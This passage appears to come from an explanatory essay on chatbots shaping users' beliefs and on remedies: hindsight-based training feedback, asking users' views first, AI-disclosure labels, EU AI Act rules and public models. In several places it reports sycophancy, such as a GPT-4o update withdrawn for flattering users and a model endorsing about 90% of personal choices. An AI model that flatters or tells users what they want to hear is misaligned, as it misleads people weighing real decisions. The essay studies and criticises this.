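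| Hidden slant | Warning writers that suggestions are biased | No reduction in the shift | Warnings may come too late once the words feel like the writer's own |
| Agreement | Letting the model reason longer | Two models stopped accepting wrong puzzle answers | One still endorsed about 90% of personal choices |
| Ready answers | Giving students hints instead of solutions | Students avoided most of the loss on a later test | Adults may choose a faster tool |
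| New ideas and wording | Giving the AI a range of characters | Less loss of variety | The variety may be shallow |

Developers could also collect ratings later, once users know how the advice turned out. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users, and partly blamed its own focus on short-term feedback. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated what would happen to a user who followed the advice, rather than waiting to find out, and based the training feedback on that outcome. In an experiment with real users, the resulting chatbot was better at helping people reach their goals than one trained on immediate feedback, and people were more satisfied with it. So honest advice doesn't have to drive customers away. But it is easier to simulate whether a product will suit a shopper than whether Dana will be glad next year that she left her firm.

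Another change is to ask for the user's answer before showing the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*, using an older kind of AI adviser. With these designs, people followed wrong advice less often than when the advice only came with an explanation. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

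Asking users for their own view before giving them a ready answer could make a sycophantic chatbot agree with them even more, because it can pick examples to fit what they said. An app could avoid this by having users write down their view without passing it to the model. This would cost almost nothing but is untested.

In the number-rule experiment, random examples helped people more than examples chosen to contradict their guesses. A chatbot designed to avoid flattery might therefore do better to show a fair sample of the evidence than to argue the other side. On a settled question, a fair sample also avoids giving a weak case equal space.

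Disclosure is the remedy lawmakers use most. Article 50 of the AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, includes a duty to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) tested labels on political messages and found that people who knew an AI had written a message were about as persuaded as everyone else. Such labels still prevent deception about who is speaking. A warning apparently makes an argument less persuasive only if it tells people which way the source leans, as in the experiments on political bias.

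### Public provision and languages

None of these measures helps people who can't use a good chatbot. Governments can pay for access or build models themselves. Estonia began giving upper-secondary students AI tools in 2025, along with training for their teachers. In the same year, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open-weight model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. It is too early to know whether either project has narrowed gaps in access to good chatbots. Training on a language doesn't guarantee good answers in it, so public buyers could require test results for each language their citizens speak.

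Access to AI alone may not help the people who need it most, as with the struggling business owners in Kenya. Paying people to check AI output, as in the economics course, costs far more than another subscription, but users of a free chatbot have to do that checking themselves.

A government that provides an AI model to the public also controls its system prompt, the hidden instructions the model is given. Publishing the prompt would let outsiders check it for a political slant, but it wouldn't let them check for a slant built into the model by training. Letting people choose among several models would be another safeguard.

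### Whether limits on influence block useful correction

A rule that discouraged chatbots from changing minds would also prevent some of the good they do. Chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories and economic misconceptions, and Gemini's blunt assessment helped Brooks give up his delusion. A company required to keep belief change below a fixed level could comply by making its chatbot worse at correcting mistakes. Warnings about political bias can also protect false beliefs.

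This objection mostly doesn't apply to Article 5, which requires significant harm as well as either a manipulative technique or the exploitation of a vulnerability. The objection applies more to a test that counts every change of mind. Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate weakened its case for conspiracies far more than its case against them, so limits on how a chatbot persuades can block less beneficial persuasion than limits on how much it persuades.

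Someone still has to decide what counts as accurate, which is fairly easy for vaccines and much harder for a forecast about tax. If a company or government decides wrongly, it could suppress a true but unpopular claim in millions of conversations. For Dana's question about leaving her firm, there may be no accurate answer to enforce. A rule could require the chatbot to describe her pension correctly and mention the reasons on both sides, but it would have to let her weigh them.
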